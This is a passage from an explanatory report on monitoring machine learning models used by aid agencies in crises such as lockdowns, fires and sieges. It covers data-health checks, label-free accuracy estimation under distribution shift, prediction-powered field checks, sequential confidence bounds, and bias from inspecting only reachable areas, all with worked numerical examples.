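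A change in how people record the data can also set off an alarm, just as a broken pipeline can. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that counts recent enquiries about a customer. If a new lender enters the market and makes an enquiry about everyone, every customer looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. In a crisis, an aid agency that rewrites its questionnaire could similarly shift poverty scores even if nobody's poverty had changed.

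One partial remedy is to run the same test on districts outside the disaster area. If their data changed on the same day, a broken feed is a likely cause. If only the affected districts changed, the disaster is the more likely cause. This comparison requires districts that the crisis has not affected. They usually exist after an earthquake, but a national lockdown affects every district.

### Checking the health of the data

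Simpler checks, which need only counts and dates, can show whether the data a model depends on are still arriving. This question is narrower, but it matters more in the first days of a crisis.

| Check | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Share of records with no value for an input, before any gap-filling | Prices stop when a market closes |
| Silent sensors | Time since the last reading, compared with the usual interval | A flood destroys a river gauge |
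| Imputed inputs | Share of the inputs behind each prediction that software filled in | A besieged district's forecast rests on repeated prices |
| Age of each source | Time since someone collected the data | A displacement estimate uses a pre-war population map |

Software that counts missing values after filling the gaps will always report zero. The age of a source should be counted from the day someone collected the data, because a system can save the same old figures in a new file every morning. A rain gauge stuck at zero still sends readings, so finding it takes a separate check for long runs of identical values. This check will also flag real dry spells, but a technician can usually tell the difference by comparing nearby gauges.

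Evidence from industry suggests that these faults are common. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team found after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another noticed that its model was processing far fewer cases than usual and traced this to an empty input. None of these organisations works in disasters, where broken feeds are presumably more frequent and staff have less time to trace them.

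Unlike a general drift alarm, a health check identifies a particular source, so an agency can work out which models are affected. If a blackout has made night lights meaningless, the agency needs to set aside a wealth map that relies on them, but it has no need to set aside a damage map made from radar images for that reason. This only works if someone has listed which models use each source. In five of the seven focus groups, teams had no systematic overview of how data reached their models, and one team spent two weeks tracing a single fault. An agency could draw up such a list in a quiet month at little cost.

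Health checks don't measure accuracy either. Leest and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that losing a whole group of inputs may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in one other input may do serious harm. A count of missing inputs gives them all equal weight. Developers can improve on this before a crisis by deleting one source at a time from past data and recording how much accuracy the model loses, as Machefer and colleagues did with the previous hunger assessment. The agency then has a rough idea of how much accuracy the model will lose if a source stops reporting, though a real siege will remove several sources at once and change the rest.

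People will also ignore checks if there are too many. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue. One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by acting only when two signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a change in the model's predictions.

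That rule would suit the hunger model that had learned to treat missing prices as a sign of a quiet district. When a siege closes the market, the share of missing prices rises and the predicted risk falls. Either change alone could be routine, but an analyst should review the district the same day if its data disappear just as its forecast improves. In wartime, the rule should also flag any district where fighting has arrived but the predicted risk has not changed at all, because a pipeline that fills gaps with old values may keep the forecast the same.

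## Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm shows that a model's inputs have changed, but an agency also needs to know how many of the model's answers are now wrong. Label-free methods estimate this number from the new inputs and outputs, using old labelled cases as a guide. They can be quite accurate when their assumptions hold, but no method can work in every crisis, however much data it has.

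### Why no method always works

The argument has five steps:

1. A label-free monitor has old labelled cases, new inputs and the model's answers for them. It has no new outcomes.
2. The same inputs can go with different outcomes. In the roof example, 500 thatched and 500 metal-roofed households included 400 poor ones before the lockdown and 750 after it.
3. The model's answers depend only on its inputs, so they are the same in both situations.
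4. The monitor therefore receives identical data in both situations and has no basis for giving different estimates.
5. The model's true error rate is 20% in one situation and 35% in the other, so any single estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, since the other steps are hard to dispute. A larger sample doesn't help, because a million households can have the same roofs and different incomes just as a thousand can. Without assumptions about what the crisis changed, the roof model's error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. A method can narrow this range only by assuming that some changes did not occur.

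*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of this for retraining a model with old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. It constructs two situations with the same new inputs but opposite labels. Any rule an algorithm learns has error rates that add to 100% across the two situations, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

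Both situations satisfy the covariate shift assumption that the relation between input and outcome stays fixed. The proof works because none of the new inputs appears in the old data, so the old labels give no information about them. Families living under tarpaulins would be an example. Assuming that old and new inputs have similar distributions does not solve the problem alone, and neither does assuming that one simple rule works well on both. Together the two assumptions are enough, but an agency can't check the second without new labels.

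*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for accuracy. Without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumed type of shift leave just one possible P(y | x). Without such assumptions, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new situation.

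Experiments agree with the theory. *When to Trust a PFN* reports tests in which concept shifts cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the monitor's detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept shift changed none of the warning measures. Both experiments changed the outcomes but not the inputs, so they don't show how often real crises do the same. A real crisis usually changes some inputs too, though the change in inputs may be a poor guide to how much their relationship to outcomes has changed.

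### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists covariate shift, label shift and sparse joint shift as three common assumptions about the shift. In sparse joint shift, the outcome and a few inputs change together, but the other inputs keep the same distribution for any given values of those that changed. For example, a war might change where people live and how many are poor in each region, while poor households within a region keep the same mix of roof types and goat ownership.

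Under covariate shift, an agency can reweight its old labelled cases to match the new inputs, a method called importance weighting. The roof model was wrong about 30% of thatched households and 10% of metal-roofed ones. If 75% of households now have thatch, the estimated error rate is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. The method requires the old data to include every kind of input that now occurs.

Knowing whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label can help an agency choose between assuming label shift and covariate shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of pneumonia. An outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change its symptoms, so label shift is plausible. It is also plausible for damage maps, because damage causes the building's appearance. In hunger forecasts, inputs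 such as drought and fighting cause hunger, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. This is only a rule of thumb, and the covariate shift assumption fails if aid convoys reach a district for the first time, because the same drought will then cause less hunger than before.

### Estimating how common each outcome is now

The method of Lipton and colleagues, black box shift estimation, assumes label shift. It starts with the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. Before the crisis, the roof model classified 350 of 400 poor households as poor (87.5%), along with 150 of the 600 others (25%). Under label shift these rates stay the same. If q is the new share of poor households, then

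share classified as poor = 0.875 · q + 0.25 · (1 − q)

When poor families arrive and better-off ones leave, the model classifies 75% of households as poor. Solving the equation gives q = 80%, which is the true share of poor households. The model misses 12.5% of the poor households and wrongly includes 25% of the others, so it misclassifies 10% + 5% = 15% of all households, which is also the true error rate. With more than two outcomes, there is one such equation for each, and a computer solves them together.

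| Situation | True error | Reweighting by roof type | Label-shift estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Programme moves to villages with more thatch | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Poor families arrive, better-off ones leave | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Lockdown wipes out wages | 35% | 20% | 20% |

Each method estimates accuracy correctly under its own assumption but is off by 10 points under the other method's. Neither detects any effect of the lockdown. Garg and colleagues give a more general example in which, for every possible classifier, a method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift.

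The label-shift method can work with an inaccurate or poorly calibrated model, but it requires old data that include every outcome and a model whose predictions vary with the true outcome. Solving the equation requires dividing by the difference between the two rates, here 0.625. With 300 households, the share classified as poor typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, which produces an error of 4 points in q. If a weak model's rates were 55% and 45%, the same variation would produce an error of 25 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the old and new samples grow, but more slowly for weaker models.

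*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the model's probabilities. The method starts from the old poverty rate, adjusts each household's probability to fit that rate, averages the results to get a new rate, and repeats. In the example, the estimates rise from 55% to 65% to 71%, and eventually to 80%. This method treats the model's outputs as the true probabilities in the old data, so good calibration matters more.

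The label-shift method occasionally gives an impossible estimate, which shows that its assumption has failed. If the model classified 95% of households as poor, the equation would give a poverty rate of 112%. Label shift alone could not produce that share of positive classifications in a large sample, so something else must have changed. Most wrong estimates look more plausible, though. When the programme moves to villages with more thatch, the method gives a poverty rate of 80%, but the true rate is 55%.

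### Using the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. In the roof example, this estimate gives the same results as reweighting because the model's probabilities were correct for each roof type before the crisis. Neural networks are often less well calibrated. In Garg and colleagues' tests on satellite images, average confidence differed from true accuracy by a mean of 34 percentage points, and by 13 after they recalibrated the model on old data.

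"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy by counting how many answers have a confidence above a threshold. Suppose a damage model is right about 80 of 100 old test buildings. ATC sets the threshold so that 80 of the buildings are above it, say at 0.70. These need not be the same 80 that the model got right, because only the totals have to match. If 600 of 1,000 buildings in a new disaster have a confidence above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The method assumes that the same threshold would still make the totals match in the new disaster.

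Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with the disagreement rate between two copies of a model trained with different random choices. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after recalibration on old data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
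| Online reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in all five tests, and its error of 2.7 points on satellite images would be good enough for most decisions. But its error was much larger when a familiar class contained new subgroups, for example when a network had to recognise dogs of breeds that were not in its training data. A new disaster is probably closer to this case, since "damaged" is a familiar class but the damage looks different.

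Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simple model with one reliable cue and one that is only sometimes right. If the second cue is right less often, accuracy and the ATC estimate fall together. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable cue becomes fainter. This might happen in a damage map if rubble is harder to see in the new images than it was in images of past earthquakes.

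Whether ATC detects unfamiliar inputs depends on how they affect the network's confidence. The poverty model whose estimates narrowed to between 37% and 43% would have low confidence everywhere, so ATC would correctly indicate a problem. The hunger model's confidence in "no crisis" rose to 99.97% in extreme rain, which would exceed almost any threshold, so ATC would count those forecasts as correct.

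*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that methods based only on a model's own outputs inherit its biases, which grow under distribution shift. Its method, FRAP, adds the predictions of a large general-purpose model. FRAP first adjusts that model's confidence to resemble the original model's, then combines the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It estimates accuracy from how closely the original model's predictions match the combined ones. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods. The benefit may be smaller for damage maps, because an outside model helps only if it avoids the original model's mistakes, and the vision-language model that Wang and colleagues tested also needed local labels.

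Guarantees for monitoring without labels rely on calibration assumptions that are hard to validate, but a few new labels can remove the need for these assumptions (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*).

### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the old data equally well and still give different answers in a crisis. Suppose that in the old data every thatched house has an earth floor and every metal-roofed house has a cement floor. A rule based on roofs and a rule based on floors make the same mistakes on that data. If 300 of 1,000 new households have thatched roofs and cement floors, the rules disagree on 30% of households. One rule must be wrong in each of these cases, so their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one rule has an error rate of 15% or more.

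Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both rules can be wrong about the same household. After the lockdown they still agree about everyone.

Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in a monitor called D3M, which raises an alarm but doesn't estimate accuracy. It works in three stages:

1. **Training.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible scores for each class. The average prediction over that range is the model's official answer.
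2. **Calibration.** The software draws a batch of old cases that it did not use for training, say 50. It samples plausible scores for each case, converts them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. It does this many times and records the highest share of the 50 answers that differed from the official ones. It then repeats the process for many more batches.
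3. **Use.** The software does the same with 50 new cases. It raises an alarm if their highest disagreement reaches a chosen percentile of the old values.

For example, if the highest disagreement was below 24% in nine out of ten old batches, a new value of 34% would trigger an alarm set at the 90th percentile. Because the software picks classes at random according to the model's own probabilities, much of the disagreement reflects the model's uncertainty about each case. In practice, D3M is therefore closer to the confidence-based methods than the idea of rival models suggests.

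If the data haven't changed, D3M gives false alarms at about the chosen rate, here 10%. Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised two-class version that searches all rival models that fit the old data well. This version keeps its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level when a shift is harmless, and it detects a harmful shift with high probability if the batch is large enough and rival models can disagree more on the new data than on the old. If they can't disagree more, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive. Training a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

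These results assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so they do not cover concept shift. The idealised version also defines a harmful shift by disagreement between models, which matches a real loss of accuracy only under further conditions.

The next table gives detection rates for three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that fits rival models to each new batch.

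| Shift | New cases | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

These are good results for such small samples. On the photographs, a drift test on the model's outputs detected the shift only 12% of the time with 50 cases. But D3M's results for heart patients varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases, and its detection rate with 20 cases was lower than with 10.

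Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from later half-years. Accuracy hardly changed, and D3M gave few false alarms. In a separate test, they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, which reduced accuracy. D3M detected the drop, but so did every other method they tried, so the test is weak evidence for D3M in particular.

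D3M doesn't need the training data after deployment, so an aid agency could run it in a field office without keeping sensitive records of refugees there. Detectron needs that data and retrains models on site, which is much harder to do safely during a crisis.

### Counterfactual model testing

The methods so far assume that the inputs are recorded correctly. Suppose nobody's circumstances change, but a database error loses the roof type of half the thatched households and the software fills in "metal". The records now show 250 thatched roofs and 750 metal ones. Reweighting by roof type gives an estimated error rate of 15%, as if the programme had moved to a better-off district. The actual error rate is 30%, because the model misses 225 poor households and wrongly includes 75 others.

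In October 2026, Leest and colleagues proposed reproducing such faults on old labelled data. In the example, an engineer would change half the thatched roofs in the old survey to metal at random, run the model and count its mistakes, which gives the correct 30%. The full method has five steps:

1. Use the pipeline's logs to find out which inputs have a fault and how many cases it affects.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old labelled data.
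3. Reweight the old cases so that their unaffected inputs match the new ones, which accounts for a change in the population.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its answers with the known outcomes.
5. Undo one fault at a time and repeat the test, to see how much accuracy a repair would restore.

Leest and colleagues cover six types of fault. The crisis examples in the table are hypothetical.

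| Fault | Evidence in the logs | Example in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | More blanks in one input | Interviewers can't ask about income |
| Failed match between tables | A group of inputs is missing together | New camp codes are not in the census table |
| Old saved data | Time since the last update | The population map predates the war |
| Late records | Delay in incoming reports | Displacement reports arrive a week late |
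| Changed conversion | The same source value gives a different input | Software stops converting prices into dollars |
| Mixed software versions | Version used for each record | Old and new questionnaires run side by side |

The method was tested by adding artificial faults to real datasets whose populations also differed. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

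| Test | Assume no change | Reweighting only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 TableShift tasks, missing data | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers who cancel, missing data | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Music subscribers who cancel, old saved data | 12.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Loan defaults, missing data | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The full method did best in each of these tests, but not on every measure. Assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate of the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data. Leest and colleagues also gave the method full information about each fault. When they combined four faults and withheld information about some of them, the estimates became less accurate, but information about just one fault was enough to beat ordinary reweighting on average in every dataset.

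The estimates of what a repair would achieve may be especially useful in a crisis, when technicians are scarce. In a 12-week simulation with the music subscribers, one failed match affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would have barely improved accuracy. A wrong payment conversion mattered more. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more cancellations.

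The same simulation included a sudden real change in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, even without the artificial faults. The method did not detect the fall, and the true outcomes only became available after 37 days. This is only one case, and its cause is unknown, but it is the part of the study that most resembles a crisis.

Data missing not at random cause another problem. In the roof example, suppose all 250 lost records belonged to poor households. The new records would look the same and the test would still give 30%, but the model's true error rate would be 45%. Leest and colleagues assigned missing values at random in their main experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence about a siege that cuts off the poorest districts first.

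### What the methods could catch in a crisis

| Method | Damage map | Displaced population | Proxies that do not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-shift estimate | A new share of damaged buildings, if damage looks as it did before | A new poverty rate, if poor households live as they did before | Nothing |
| ATC | Unfamiliar images that lower confidence | Unfamiliar households that lower confidence | Nothing |
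| D3M | Damage that makes the model's plausible answers diverge | New arrivals who do the same | Nothing |
| Counterfactual testing | Cloud or badly aligned images | Phone outages and old population maps | Only faults in the records |

For a damage map, the label-shift method could in principle handle the difference between the Eaton fire, which damaged 14% of buildings, and the Palisades fire, which damaged 65%. Suppose a model flagged 80% of damaged buildings and 10% of intact ones in past disasters. If it now flags 55.5% of all buildings, the estimate is 65% damaged. If it flags only 1%, the estimate is an impossible −13%, which shows that damage no longer looks the way it did. The unadapted model found almost no damage in the Eaton fire, so this check might well have caught the failure.

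Even a correct ATC estimate might not have helped there, because 85.7% accuracy would have looked reassuring. An agency needs to estimate how many damaged buildings the model finds, not just its overall accuracy.

Counterfactual testing could measure the effect of known problems with the images. An engineer could shift the images of a past disaster by five metres, or cover part of them with cloud, and see how much worse the map becomes. Leest and colleagues tested the method only on tables of data, so this would be a new use of it. The method can't reproduce a type of damage that the old images don't contain.

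Counterfactual testing seems most promising for displacement estimates based on phones. In the example town of 100,000 people with 30,000 phones, an analyst could take an ordinary day before the crisis and delete half the phones at random. The method that only counts active phones would report 50,000 people displaced on a day when nobody had fled. The analyst needs to know only how extensive the outage was during the crisis, though an outage can be hard to tell apart from people leaving.

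An agency that uses a poverty model on a changed population cannot determine from roof data alone whether to use the covariate-shift or the label-shift estimate. Families living under tarpaulins fit neither assumption. D3M may raise an alarm for them if the model's predictions for their homes are uncertain, which would at least be a reason to send someone to visit.

None of the four methods can detect that the bricklayer's family has become poor, because the family's survey answers are correct and unchanged. But a monitor can use information that the model lacks. In the earlier example of households that stopped eating meat, the agency could reweight the old survey by meat consumption as well as roof type. It would then correctly estimate that the roof model now misses 300 poor households with metal roofs, up from 50. This works only if the old survey asked about meat and households that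 eat none are as likely to be poor as before.

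## Checking a model with a few labels from the field

The surest way to find out that the bricklayer's family has become poor is to send an interviewer. Suppose that after the lockdown an agency draws 100 households at random, measures their consumption and compares the results with the roof model's predictions. It should find about 35 mistakes, compared with about 20 if the lockdown had changed nothing. Chance typically moves either count by 4 or 5, so 100 interviews are usually enough to tell the two situations apart, even though the roof data look identical in both.

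Checking a model on a random sample of labeled cases avoids the limit on label-free methods because the sample contains new outcomes. The check also requires no assumption about the type of shift, since mistakes are on average as common in the sample as in the whole population.

Field checks can also reveal failures that an accuracy figure hides. A random sample of 100 buildings after the Eaton fire would have included about 14 damaged ones, and the unadapted damage model would have labeled nearly all of those as intact.

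### Combining field checks with predictions

A hundred checks give only a rough estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make this estimate more precise by using predictions for every case. The basic formula is older, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the difference estimator from survey statistics.

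Suppose a damage map covers 10,000 buildings. A second model labels the same buildings and disagrees with the map on 10% of them, so the predicted error rate is 0.10. Inspectors then visit 100 buildings drawn at random. They find that the map is wrong about 25, of which the second model had flagged only 10. The prediction is therefore 0.15 too low:

corrected error = average predicted error, all cases + average (true error − predicted error), checked cases

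corrected error = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

The true error for a building is 1 if the map is wrong and 0 if it is right. The predicted error is 1 if the second model disagrees with the map and 0 if it agrees.

A plain count of the inspectors' results also gives 25%. The predictions help when the sample is unrepresentative. If the inspectors happened to draw 13 flagged buildings instead of 10, they might find 28 mistakes, and the plain count would give 28%. The formula would still give 0.10 + (0.28 − 0.13) = 0.25, because it corrects for the extra flagged buildings in the sample.

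The uncertainty of the estimate has two sources:

standard error = √(s²/n + v²/N)

Here n is the number of checked cases, and s² is the variance of the difference between true and predicted error among them. N is the number of cases with predictions, and v² is the variance of the predicted error. If the map is wrong about every building the second model flags, s² is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and v² is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The two terms are 0.001275 and 0.000009, which gives a standard error of 0.036 and a 95% interval from 18% to 32%.

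More than 99% of the variance comes from the 100 field checks. Predictions for a million buildings would leave the standard error at 0.036, while 400 checks would halve it to 0.018. The second model is still useful, because without it inspectors would need about 146 checks to match the precision they get with 100.

In six applications to real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer labels to establish a result when they also used a model's predictions. To show that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015, for example, they needed 21 labelled plots with satellite predictions and 35 without. Treating the satellite predictions as the truth gave a narrow confidence interval that did not contain the correct figure.

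Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise than a plain count. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions. With very few checks, even the adjusted estimate can be less precise. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. That threshold is about 0.10 with 100 checks and 0.24 with 20.

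An agency short of labels can misjudge its model's error if it uses the same field checks to retrain the model and to measure the error. Song and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on house prices predicted partly from night lights and road length. In the worst case, 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. When they used separate data for training and checking, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time. If labels are too scarce to set some aside, the agency can divide them into, say, five groups and predict each group with a model trained on the other four.

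### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A crisis can last for years, so one check is not enough. If nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. An agency that tests a fresh sample every month would then have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Adding each month's labels to the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after every new observation. Dividing the 10% among the checks prevented this but made the bound much too cautious. In one version, which halved the allowed error at every check, the bound did not tighten as data accumulated.

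A confidence sequence is designed for repeated looks. It gives a new interval after each observation, with the guarantee

P(every interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5%, an official can check the interval every day and stop at any time, and the chance that any interval ever misses the true value is at most 5%. An ordinary interval has this guarantee only for a sample size fixed before anyone sees the data, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. Intervals that allow daily checking are wider at any given moment, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that they still shrink almost as fast as ordinary ones as data accumulate.

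Podkopaev and Ramdas use such a sequence to detect harmful shifts only. They call a shift harmful if

new error > old error + tolerance

The method computes an upper bound on the old error from labelled cases collected before deployment, and a lower bound on the new error that it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chooses. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a level chosen in advance, even if the data keep changing.

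The roof model's old error was 20%. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas' simulations, 1,000 old cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, which would put the upper bound on the old error at 22.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the new error passes 27.5%. The true error after the lockdown is 35%, so enough interviews will set off the alarm. When poor families arrive and better-off ones leave, the error falls to 15% and the test should not raise an alarm, although a drift detector would.

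The lack of an alarm could be a mistake, because in this case the number of poor households the model misses doubles. The method can monitor other measures of error, including ones that give some mistakes more weight. An agency that cares most about missed households should therefore choose its measure before it starts monitoring.

### The prediction-powered risk monitor

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined this test with prediction-powered estimation. Their monitor works in five steps:

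1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound on the model's normal error.
2. In each round, collect at least one new true label and a larger batch of unlabelled cases.
3. Let another model label the whole batch, and use the true labels to correct the resulting error estimate, as in the damage-map example.
4. Average the corrected estimates from all rounds so far and compute a lower bound that allows for repeated looks.
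5. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the second model is. Zhang and colleagues generally set this limit at 25%, which is fairly lenient. They used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per round. The table shows the approximate round in which the true average error passed its limit and the rounds in which two monitors raised an alarm.

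| Case study | Error passes limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first case, saving about 40 labels, and by 12% in the second, saving about 30. These gains are modest, as one would expect from the standard error formula. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the test.

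A better second model can also lead to an earlier alarm. In the language-model case, the alarm came on average in round 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and in round 450 with the best, GPT-4.1. A very weak second model could even delay the alarm, because the bound has to allow for corrected estimates that can take a wider range of values than the true error. An agency without a second model can use the original model's own probabilities. In a version of the photograph test that measured squared error, this brought the alarm forward from round 790 to round 760.

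In a third case study, on a radio receiver, labels were unusually easy to get. The transmitter regularly sends test symbols that are known in advance, so the receiver can count its errors. Humanitarian models have no equivalent, and collecting each label may require a trip.

Both this monitor and the version for changing data by Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began, so they can respond much too slowly in a sudden crisis. In the language-model case, the harder questions started in round 200, but the average did not pass the limit until round 280. Suppose an agency has monitored the roof model for 24 months at an error rate of 20% when the lockdown raises the rate to 35%. The average then takes another 12 months to reach 25%, even if the agency knows every month's error exactly.

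The agency can avoid this by starting a new monitor on the day the crisis begins. If the start isn't obvious, it can start a new test every round and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This will probably produce a false alarm eventually, but Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that limits how often this happens. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 rounds. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a related method that, on average, detects larger rises in error sooner.

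### Conformal martingales

Conformal martingales also allow continuous monitoring, but they test whether new cases still resemble earlier ones. The method scores how well each case fits, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks it against the cases so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The software makes imaginary bets that poor fits will be more common than that, and raises an alarm if its stake grows, say, a hundredfold. With that threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

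These bets can give strong evidence of a shift. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tested them on wine-quality data, and the stake began to rise soon after the data changed and eventually grew by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. But the method does not measure how much accuracy the model has lost. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar results. When the data had already shifted before monitoring began, the stakes did not grow at all, because later cases resembled the first ones. An agency that starts collecting labels only after an earthquake would have this problem unless it also included cases from before it.

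### When inspectors reach only safe areas

All the estimates above require the checked cases to be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. In a war, inspectors are more likely to check the places they can reach.

Suppose half of the 10,000 buildings on the damage map are in safe areas, where the map mislabels 10% of them, and half are near the fighting, where it mislabels 40%. The overall error is still 25%. The second model flags 10% of the buildings in each half. Its flags include every mistake in the safe areas but only a quarter of the mistakes near the fighting, perhaps because the damage there is unfamiliar.

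| Buildings checked | Estimated error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the whole area | 25% | 17% to 33% |
| The same 100, plus predictions | 25% | 18% to 32% |
| 100 at random from the safe half | 10% | 4% to 16% |
| The same 100, plus predictions | 10% | 9.4% to 10.6% |

When inspectors check only the safe half, the estimate is 15 points too low, and the predictions make the problem worse. The second model agrees perfectly with the inspectors there, so the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. The agency gets a very narrow interval that is far from the true value. A monitor that received only these labels would track the error in safe areas and would probably never raise an alarm.

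Song and colleagues found the same weakness in the house-price data. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as others to have a label. Every method gave biased results, including the plain analysis of labelled homes, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

However, convenient sampling doesn't always distort the result. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) simulated six habits of field teams in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on each field, so the true accuracy of a crop map is known. Favouring large fields overstated the map's score by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying near roads made almost no difference, because the map did about equally well far from them. Near a front line, the buildings, the damage and the quality of the data may all differ from those in safe areas, so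 sampling in safe areas is likely to bias the result more than staying near roads did.

### Weighting by the chance of a visit

An agency can correct for unequal access if it knows each building's chance of selection and no chance is zero. Suppose 5,000 buildings are in a safe area and 5,000 are near the fighting, and the agency can check 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, chosen at random. It finds that the model is wrong about 9 buildings in the safe area and 4 near the fighting, a raw error rate of 13%. Each checked building represents about 56 buildings in the safe area but 500 near the fighting. Weighting the checks accordingly gives an estimated error rate of 25%.

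The weighted estimate is much less precise, with a 95% interval from 10% to 40%. A common measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 36, so the 100 checks give roughly the precision of 36 equally weighted ones. But the ten visits near the fighting remove the bias. The agency should draw the list of buildings before the inspectors set out and record every building they fail to reach. If inspectors replace an unreachable building with the house next door, the selection probabilities are no longer correct.

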